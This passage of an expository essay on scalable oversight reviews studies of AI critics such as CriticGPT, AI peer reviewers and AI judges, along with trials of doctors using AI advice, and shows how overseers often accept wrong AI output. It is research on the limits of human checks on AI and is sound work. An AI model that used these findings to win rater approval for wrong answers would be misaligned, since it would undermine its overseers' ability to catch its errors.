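An AI critic can help people decide what to check. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find faults in summaries of written passages, including some with a deliberately planted flaw. People who saw AI critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the faults reported with AI help to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without it.

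The critiques therefore did not make people noticeably less accurate about each fault, but people reported more faults in total, so they also reported more invalid ones. They could check any critique against the passage, so they needed patience more than special knowledge.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code review, a task that requires training. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise computer code. Although the human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program, CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs planted by other contractors than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge. For example, they didn't know some of the software libraries.

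Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. They often deleted its comments, so they reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself. But they kept some of the false comments and reported more imaginary bugs than unaided reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that listed more faults caught more real bugs and also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

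Their method also shows how hard it can be to judge a critique. They had contractors plant a bug and describe it before anyone rated the critiques, partly because raters might struggle to assess a critique that made an obscure claim. Raters who had the description agreed with one another more than raters who did not. Overseers in real use would have no such description, because nobody would have planted the bug.

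In another test, CriticGPT examined training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it found a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of such answers. Some of this difference must arise because CriticGPT chose which answers to question. The 24% may also include cases in which a false critique persuaded the rater.

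### Specialists check the critics

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it was important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

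| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AIs made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. About a quarter of their criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of these were correct. The comparison may slightly favor the AIs, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and may have included more minor points. Still, these models were already comparable to specialists at finding faults, and newer models are probably better.

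Between 14% and 18% of the AIs' criticisms were wrong or unclear. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a non-expert could identify these, but the scientists' comments suggest which ones would be hardest. The scientists complained most often that the AI did not know what was normal in the field (54 of their 260 comments about weaknesses). For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. A specialist explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, usually keep this material within the laboratory. The criticism was reasonable by general scientific standards, and an outsider could not have told from the paper that it conflicted with the field's normal practice.

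Another 37 of the AI's comments described information as missing when it was in the paper. One comment from Claude Opus 4.5 was that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. A careful reader from another field might have found that passage, but a lay reader might have read the equation without realising that it answered the criticism.

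Even specialists found some of these judgements difficult. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on how important it was only 60% of the time. An expert has to decide which faults matter, and a longer list makes that harder.

Using another AI to check the critic may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues built an automatic grader that agreed with the scientists' individual ratings about as often as the scientists agreed with one another. But in their later benchmark, 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed the three tests when graded automatically, compared with 60% when scientists did the grading. The two figures may come from different sets of reviews, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the automatic grader passes too many criticisms.

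### How near-experts and specialists respond to an AI's verdict

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared how people with different depths of knowledge responded when an AI judge disagreed with them. They hired four computer science experts and one mathematics expert to assess AI-written reports on research questions. In the near-expert condition, people chose existing questions in or near their field. In the specialist condition, they wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately.

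Most participants took part in both conditions, so the comparison is mainly between topics they knew fairly well and topics they knew very well. These near-experts knew their subject better than the doctor in the chemistry case knows organic chemistry.

In one task, participants marked passages that did not help to answer the question, and an AI judge did the same. The researchers then showed participants 151 disagreements, with the AI's reasoning where it was available. Participants could keep their own verdict, switch to the AI's, or call the difference a matter of opinion. Near-experts and specialists kept their own verdict about equally often, 15% to 17% of the time. But near-experts switched to the AI's verdict more often, while specialists were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion (p = 0.004).

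There was no answer key, so some of the near-experts who switched may have been correcting a mistake. Specialists had also written the questions, which gave them a clearer idea of what they wanted to know. And with only five participants, one or two people's habits could have affected the result. Still, if near-experts are more easily persuaded, an AI's reasoning will have more influence on people who are less able to check it.

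When people rated the reports on separate aspects of quality, the AI judge's overall preference matched near-experts' in 67% of comparisons and specialists' in 59%. A developer who tested the AI only against near-experts might overestimate how well it matches specialists. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked whether cited sources fully supported particular claims. They agreed with the AI 69% of the time, and in 85% of the disagreements, the AI had accepted support that the researcher considered incomplete.

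### Finding a fault and recognising one

Critiques can largely replace an expert's ability to find possible faults, but not the ability to tell which ones are real. In the chemistry case, a critic would be right to say that the base is too bulky for Zaitsev's rule. But if the student had used sodium ethoxide, a much smaller base, the AI's original answer would have been correct and the same critique false. A chemist would see the difference immediately, and the doctor might work it out by looking up the two bases, but the lay rater would find both critiques equally convincing.

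Suppose an AI produces 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. A critic reports a fault in 18 of the wrong answers but also in 24 of the 80 right ones. Judges reject an answer if they believe the critique and approve it otherwise.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Believes every critique | 18 | 24 | 74 |
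| Believes half of the critiques at random | 9 | 12 | 77 |
| Believes 90% of true critiques and 10% of false ones | 16 | 2 | 94 |

The critic makes the discerning judge much more accurate, but the two judges who can't tell true critiques from false ones would have given more correct verdicts by ignoring it. Using the critic does help those two catch some errors, and that might be worth the extra rejections if approving a wrong answer is dangerous and rejecting a right one only wastes time.

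A judge also has to become more discerning as the AI improves. If 20 of the 100 answers are wrong, the critic raises accuracy when the judge is at least a third more likely to believe a true critique than a false one. If only five are wrong and the critic is no better, the judge must be more than six times as likely to believe a true one. Most of the critic's complaints are then false alarms, so the judge needs to know more for the critic to help.

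Better critics would make fewer false complaints, and they could also give the judge something to check. In Elasky and colleagues' programming example, the critic supplied a small test case that the judge could work through without having found the bug. Bowman and colleagues' participants similarly asked for quotations from a story. For the chemistry question, a critic could provide measured results for the same reaction with a bulky base and a small one. A lay rater could see which product was more common with each base, but would still have to trust that the measurements were genuine and that the two experiments were comparable.

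## Who gains more from AI advice in medicine, novices or experts?

Medical researchers often give the same task to people with different levels of training, which experiments on debate and critique have seldom done. Doctors train in recognised stages, from student to resident (a qualified doctor training in a specialty) to specialist. Many cases also have a known answer. For example, a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous. Dozens of trials have compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI advice.

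The common conclusion that novices gain most seems to be true on average for skin cancer, but results elsewhere are mixed. A large gain doesn't show that someone is good at checking the AI, because they can improve simply by copying it.

### How a doctor's task differs from an overseer's

A doctor who uses diagnostic AI decides what is wrong with a patient, whereas an overseer decides whether the AI's output is good enough to approve. The doctor can ignore the AI and still be right, because they have separate evidence, such as the X-ray. The AI also usually gives a diagnosis or a probability rather than an argument, and it has not been trained on the doctor's approval, so it has had no chance to learn what persuades doctors.

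The other main difference is that medical AI is often no better than a specialist. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis that found AI about as accurate as expert dermatologists, though only 3 of its 53 studies were prospective (they followed new patients instead of using old records). Medical trials therefore mostly show what happens when some of the people are worse than the AI and others are as good or better, whereas in scalable oversight everyone may be worse than the AI.

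### The evidence that novices gain most

The best evidence comes from skin cancer. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, pooled ten studies of clinicians diagnosing with and without AI. The table shows the share of cancers they caught (sensitivity) and the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared (specificity). The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show how much AI reduced each kind of mistake.

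| Group | Cancers caught, without and with AI | Harmless lesions cleared, without and with AI | Fall in missed cancers | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8%, 86.5% | 79.2%, 87.2% | 26% | 38% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8%, 85.4% | 80.1%, 87.6% | 34% | 38% |
| Family doctors, nurse practitioners and students | 66.3%, 79.3% | 70.1%, 80.9% | 39% | 36% |

With AI, the least specialised group gained 13 points in sensitivity and 11 in specificity, which brought them to about the level of dermatologists working without AI.

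Later studies found similar patterns. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested an AI called PanDerm with 41 clinicians. Accuracy rose by 17% for those with low competence, 12% for medium and 6% for high. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that AI advice raised non-specialists' accuracy on stroke treatment from 60.0% to 84.6%, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* also concludes that less experienced readers generally gain most.

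Novices gain more partly because they have more room to improve. Someone who is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, while someone who is right 60% of the time can gain 40. In the skin cancer data, AI reduced false alarms by almost the same proportion in all three groups, but it reduced missed cancers by a larger proportion among the less specialised clinicians. The novices' advantage therefore depends on which mistakes we count and whether we measure the change in percentage points or as a proportion.

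The design of the studies also makes the advantage uncertain. The three groups came from overlapping but different sets of studies, with different images and AIs. In nine of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, the same person diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it. A second look can improve a diagnosis even if the AI contributes nothing, and a student may benefit more from another look than a dermatologist.

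### What happens across medicine

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, looked beyond skin cancer. Theirs is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied instead of calculating one overall effect. They included 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, and 34 of these examined expertise. Some measured trust or acceptance of advice rather than accuracy. Among those that compared improvements in performance:

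- nine found similar gains for experts and non-experts,
- six found larger gains for non-experts, and
- two found larger gains for experts.

Counting studies this way gives small and large studies equal weight, and a small study may find similar gains for novices and experts only because it could not detect a difference. Still, if novices reliably gained much more than experts, we would expect more than six of these studies to show it.

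Experts tended to be more sceptical. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted AI less or considered it less helpful. Experts also followed its advice less often in five of ten studies, while the other five found no clear relationship. Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mainly affects how readily someone accepts advice. Whether accepting it helps depends on how good that person is compared with the AI.

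Results vary between individual studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gave 42 doctors suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% for senior ones, and the two gains did not differ significantly. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior residents gained 4.3 points in accuracy, compared with 3.1 for junior residents and 1.6 for consultants. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction*, a study of complications after transplants, found that senior radiologists gained more than junior ones, but it had only six participants.

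Small samples can also make novices appear to gain most. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues, 2024), six residents read 40 sets of images, then read them again with GPT-4's help. The least experienced residents improved most, but the study had only two residents at each level of experience. Across all six, the number of readings that included the right diagnosis rose from 181 to 188 out of 240, a difference that could be due to chance.

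Researchers do not agree on who counts as a novice. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, list one study in which high experience meant more than three years and another in which a radiologist with 13 years' experience counted as junior. They regrouped readers by years of practice and found that AI raised sensitivity by 15 percentage points for those with less than five years, 14 for those with five to nine, and 8 for those with ten or more. But many studies had only one reader in a group, and the least experienced group's sensitivity without AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 77%.

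*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on lung scans, reports a gain of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because only one study measured the gain for seniors and the studies defined "junior" differently.

### A study of 140 radiologists

The most careful test of who gains from AI is by Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and gave the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. Most radiologists read 30 cases without AI and 30 different cases with it. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without AI. The AI gave its own probabilities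 but no explanation.

A panel of five expert radiologists provided the reference answers. If the panel put the chance of a finding at 90% and a radiologist said 70%, the radiologist's error was 20 points. Yu and colleagues defined the gain from AI as the fall in a radiologist's average error.

AI helped some radiologists and made others worse. The effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. These changes look small because most findings are absent from most X-rays, so average errors were only about 6 to 14 points to begin with. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

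Yu and colleagues used radiologists' years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools to try to predict who would improve. They divided 136 of the radiologists into a group expected to gain more and a group expected to gain less. The first group improved by 0.07 points on average, and the second by 0.09. Perfect sorting would have produced a difference of about 0.83 points between the groups. Experience and specialisation therefore barely predicted who would benefit.

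Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from its advice either. The less accurate radiologists seemed to gain slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. Those who made the smallest errors alone still tended to make the smallest errors with advice. The gain depended more on whether the AI's prediction was accurate in a particular case than on the radiologist's experience.

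### How luck can imitate a benefit from AI

Yu and colleagues also showed that regression to the mean can easily lead a study to conclude wrongly that weak readers gain most. Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Suppose two radiologists, Ana and Ben, are each right on 80% of cases in the long run. They both read 20 cases. Ana is lucky and gets 18 right, while Ben is unlucky and gets 14. A radiologist at their level would get 18 or more right about one time in five, and 14 or fewer about as often. A researcher who looks only at this test would call Ana the expert (90%) and Ben the novice (70%).

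If AI advice raises both radiologists' true accuracy to 85%, each should get about 17 of another 20 cases right. Ben would appear to have gained 15 points and Ana to have lost five, although the AI helped them equally. The researcher might then decide to give the AI only to people like Ben.

The mistake comes from using the same test to measure both skill and improvement. To avoid it, the researcher could give both radiologists a third set of cases without AI and measure their improvement from that score. Ana and Ben should each get about 16 right, so they would show the same gain of five points.

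Similarly, Yu and colleagues used separate cases to measure each radiologist's skill and gain. When they used all the cases for both, radiologists seemed to gain an extra 0.36 points for every additional point of error they made without AI (p < 0.001). With separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant.

This problem affects studies that sort people by test scores, but not those that sort them by job title, because luck on a test cannot change anyone's title. It therefore does not explain the skin cancer results. It does affect claims about exceptional judges. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two best judges made no mistakes, but they were ranked as the best by their scores in those same debates. They may have been very skilled, but they would probably do a little worse on new debates.

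### Knowing how good you are

Failing to find a relationship does not prove that none exists. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the dataset Yu and colleagues used, this time including all 227 radiologists and measuring the share of findings they got right. He also measured each gain on a case that was not used to measure skill. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

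Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but the link narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The link was clearer when Martin compared radiologists who were equally well calibrated, meaning that their confidence was equally close to their actual accuracy. Among these, a radiologist who was one standard deviation more accurate gained about 0.7 points less (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate radiologists, one who was one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more (p = 0.026).

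These differences are about as large as the average gain but less than one percentage point. The link with calibration was not significant under two other definitions of calibration. In a subsample of 140 radiologists intended to match Yu and colleagues', neither link was significant, though both pointed in the same direction. Less skilled radiologists may gain a little more, but the effect is too small and uncertain to be much use for choosing individuals.

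Martin was testing an idea from *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, which he co-wrote. In that paper's experiment, members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21. The participants who gained most from AI had low ability and knew it. This makes sense because advice helps only if a person takes it at the right times.

### When the novice is a patient

In most of these studies, even the novices had medical training. Jackson and colleagues considered only studies of health professionals with relevant clinical knowledge. If people with less knowledge gained more, members of the public should gain the most.

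Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants chose among five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Some could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

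When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the AIs, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same AIs did so less than 34.5% of the time, and people without an AI had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that AI users had. Using an AI made no significant difference to whether people chose the right level of care, but the AIs alone were right only 56.3% of the time on that question, so their advice was less useful there.

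A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less than when the AI was given the full description. People often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The AIs suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than choosing at random from the AIs' suggestions. The AIs could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

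In the skin cancer studies, the AI examined the image and showed the clinician its answer, whereas the patient in this study had to decide what to tell the AI and which of its suggestions to believe. An oversight protocol that relies on a novice to ask good questions could fail in the same way, even if the AI is cooperative and can answer correctly.

The AIs were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem, so better exam scores alone would not solve it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a follow-up from August 2026, argues that tests usually begin with a well-described case and so skip the stage where patients have to explain what is wrong. Tests with simulated patients may also miss the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI playing a patient with no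 medical knowledge, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results in each scenario did not predict how real people would do. This is another reason to doubt that an AI can stand in for a human novice.

### When a person and an AI do better together

So far, a gain has meant that a person does better with AI than without it. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, in medicine and many other fields, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

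People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. The result depended on which partner was better:

| Better partner alone | Person and AI together, compared with that partner |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| The AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in one experiment. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a larger gain but still below the AI's own score. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

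This helps to explain why novices can gain more while experts remain more useful. A novice starts far below the AI's level and improves by moving towards it. An expert has less to gain, but may correct the AI's mistakes and produce a result that neither could achieve alone. Ability on the task matters here, rather than professional status. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference.

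Specialists can also fall behind the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On tasks like this, doctors are in much the same position as the people looking for fake hotel reviews. Scalable oversight is meant for situations in which the AI outperforms every available judge, and in these situations human involvement has usually lowered accuracy.

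People may work better with AI if they can learn from feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. Results tended to be better in those conditions, but the difference was uncertain, and no experiment had compared the same task with and without feedback. Overseers could practise on questions with known answers, but what they learned might not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

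### Choosing an overseer

The person who gains most from AI advice may not be the best overseer. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients. Working alone, a novice would correctly diagnose 60 and a specialist 85. The novice copies every answer from the AI and gets 80 right, a gain of 20, but catches none of its mistakes. The specialist corrects 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes but wrongly overrules four of its correct answers, and gets 88 right, a gain of only three.

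Seniority does not settle the choice either, because people with the same job can treat AI very differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected about half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. These rates alone do not show whether the radiologists had become better at recognising correct flags or had stopped questioning the AI.

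Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to AI on realistic cases before deciding who should use it. A developer could test overseers the same way, but the test would need enough cases where the AI is wrong to distinguish overseers who check its answers from those who accept them all.

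## Do experts catch wrong AI advice that novices miss?

Experts usually catch more wrong advice than novices, but in most experiments they still accept a large share of it. This is hard to see in average accuracy, because a good AI is wrong so rarely that its mistakes hardly affect the average.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each eardrum was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities that seemed to come from an AI. The researchers had made up this advice so that it was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

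| Pictures | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 64% | 75% |
| The 18 where the AI was right | 67% | 83% |
| The three where the AI was wrong | 41% | 25% |

Average accuracy rose by 11 points, although participants did 16 points worse on the pictures where the AI was wrong. We can write the average as

A = a·r + (1 − a)·w,

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, r is the person's accuracy on those cases, and w is the person's accuracy on the rest. Here a was 18/21, so the gain counted six times as much as the loss. If the AI had been right on only half the pictures and participants had trusted it as much, the gain and the loss would have roughly cancelled out. (The paper's count of individual decisions implies that accuracy rose to 78% rather than 83% where the AI was right, which would make the benefit smaller.)

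A person can misuse advice in two ways:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts the advice | Justified reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects the advice | Under-reliance | Justified rejection |

Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance. In the eardrum study, participants first gave the right answer 322 times on the three pictures where the AI was wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, they abandoned 174 of those right answers (54%).

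### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
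|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study.

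Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. If the AI had been wrong on only one mammogram in 50 and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the inexperienced group would have scored 78.5% overall and the very experienced group 81.6%. A hospital that looked only at these averages might think the two groups were almost equally good at supervising the AI, even though the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often when it was wrong.

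The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the drop may have come from harder images. Two other studies measured how well people did without advice. In the eardrum study, we can compare answers to the same three pictures before and after the wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had raised a false alarm about it.

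| Task and group | Without AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Eardrums, medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Eardrums, doctors with up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| Eardrums, doctors with 6 to 10 years' experience | 42% | 27% |
| Eardrums, doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 56% | 36% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced readers | 60% | 47% |
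| Brain scans, very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |

The brain scan study is the best evidence here that experience protects people from wrong AI advice, because the false alarms had no visible effect on the most experienced readers. But each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings.

The eardrum results are harder to interpret. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the less experienced doctors were more often misled. The most experienced doctors gave the most right answers after wrong advice, but mainly because their accuracy was higher to begin with. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's. Proportionally, though, the students lost more of their right answers, about half compared with about a third for the most experienced doctors.

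### Are some doctors simply more gullible?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays using written advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

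When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other doctors were right both times. These figures imply that specialist training helped, but radiologists were still right on only about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with about 38% for the other doctors.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible" and those who were right both times "critical". But two cases are too few to sort people this way. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting wrong advice, luck alone would make 25% of them look susceptible and 25% look critical, which is close to what they found. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be susceptible.

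The radiologists also rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no less likely to follow it. A developer may therefore learn little about how well experts would oversee AI by asking them how sceptical they are of it.

### What happens to people with no medical training?

Even the least experienced participants in these studies had some medical training, but Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public as well as doctors. The lay participants decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. A real AI advised them, and the researchers chose the images so that its advice was right for ten and wrong for two.

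Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. Among those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. By the formula above, if they trusted the AI as much, advice like this would lower their average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 63% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also found that 153 primary care physicians resisted wrong advice much better. However, the physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

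A fairer comparison for the physicians is with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most.

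Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's answer against it, while a lay person uses the AI's answer to form an opinion. In the chemistry case, the chemist would compare the product in the AI's answer with the one they expected from a bulky base, but the lay rater would have nothing to compare it with.

This also explains why the people who benefit most from AI can be the most easily misled by it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that junior readers may gain most from a correct alert and lose most from a wrong one. Both effects follow if a reader usually defers to the AI.

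### Do experts reject good advice?

Experts might avoid over-relying on AI because they trust themselves too much. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who looked for signs of abnormal growth in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Four of the doctors were experts in the condition. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares the doctors' answers to the same videos with and without AI.

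| What happened | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right, and the doctor kept a wrong answer | 113 of 183 (62%) | 41 of 57 (72%) |
| The AI was right, and the doctor gave up a right answer | 6 of 457 (1.3%) | 5 of 183 (2.7%) |
| The AI was wrong, and the doctor gave up a right answer | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change from a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was right (p = 0.042). This result covers only cases where the AI was right and the doctor changed their answer. Five of the experts' 21 changes went from right to wrong, compared with six of the non-experts' 76. Across all cases where the doctor started with the right answer and the AI agreed, the rates are 2.7% for experts and 1.3% for non-experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

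The researchers suggest that experts were reluctant to trust an algorithm. That could explain why experts more often kept a wrong answer, although this difference could also be due to chance. It doesn't explain well why experts gave up a right answer that the AI supported, since a doctor who trusted only their own judgement would have kept it. There were only four experts, so one person's habits could have produced much of the pattern.

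Experts were more confident than non-experts but almost equally likely to follow wrong AI advice. In interviews, doctors often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, except to say that it "did not feel right".

Under-reliance matters for training as well as diagnosis. If overseers reject correct answers, the AI learns not to give them. An expert who overrules a more capable AI too often could therefore make it worse while appearing careful.

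### Does training in AI make doctors more careful?

Doctors might resist wrong advice better if they understood how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half received the model's original suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

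The physicians scored 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The score covered the quality of their reasoning as well as the diagnosis. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI.

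The course was therefore not enough to prevent over-reliance. Every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether the course reduced over-reliance. The trial also cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice, because everyone had access to the AI.

A more specific warning seems to have helped. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training took a similar test, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half saw figures for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

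The general course taught doctors that the AI could be wrong, while the light indicated which answer might be wrong. But using the light meant relying on the other models, and if those models made the same mistake as the AI, a green light could make doctors more likely to accept it.

### Does it help to decide before seeing the advice?

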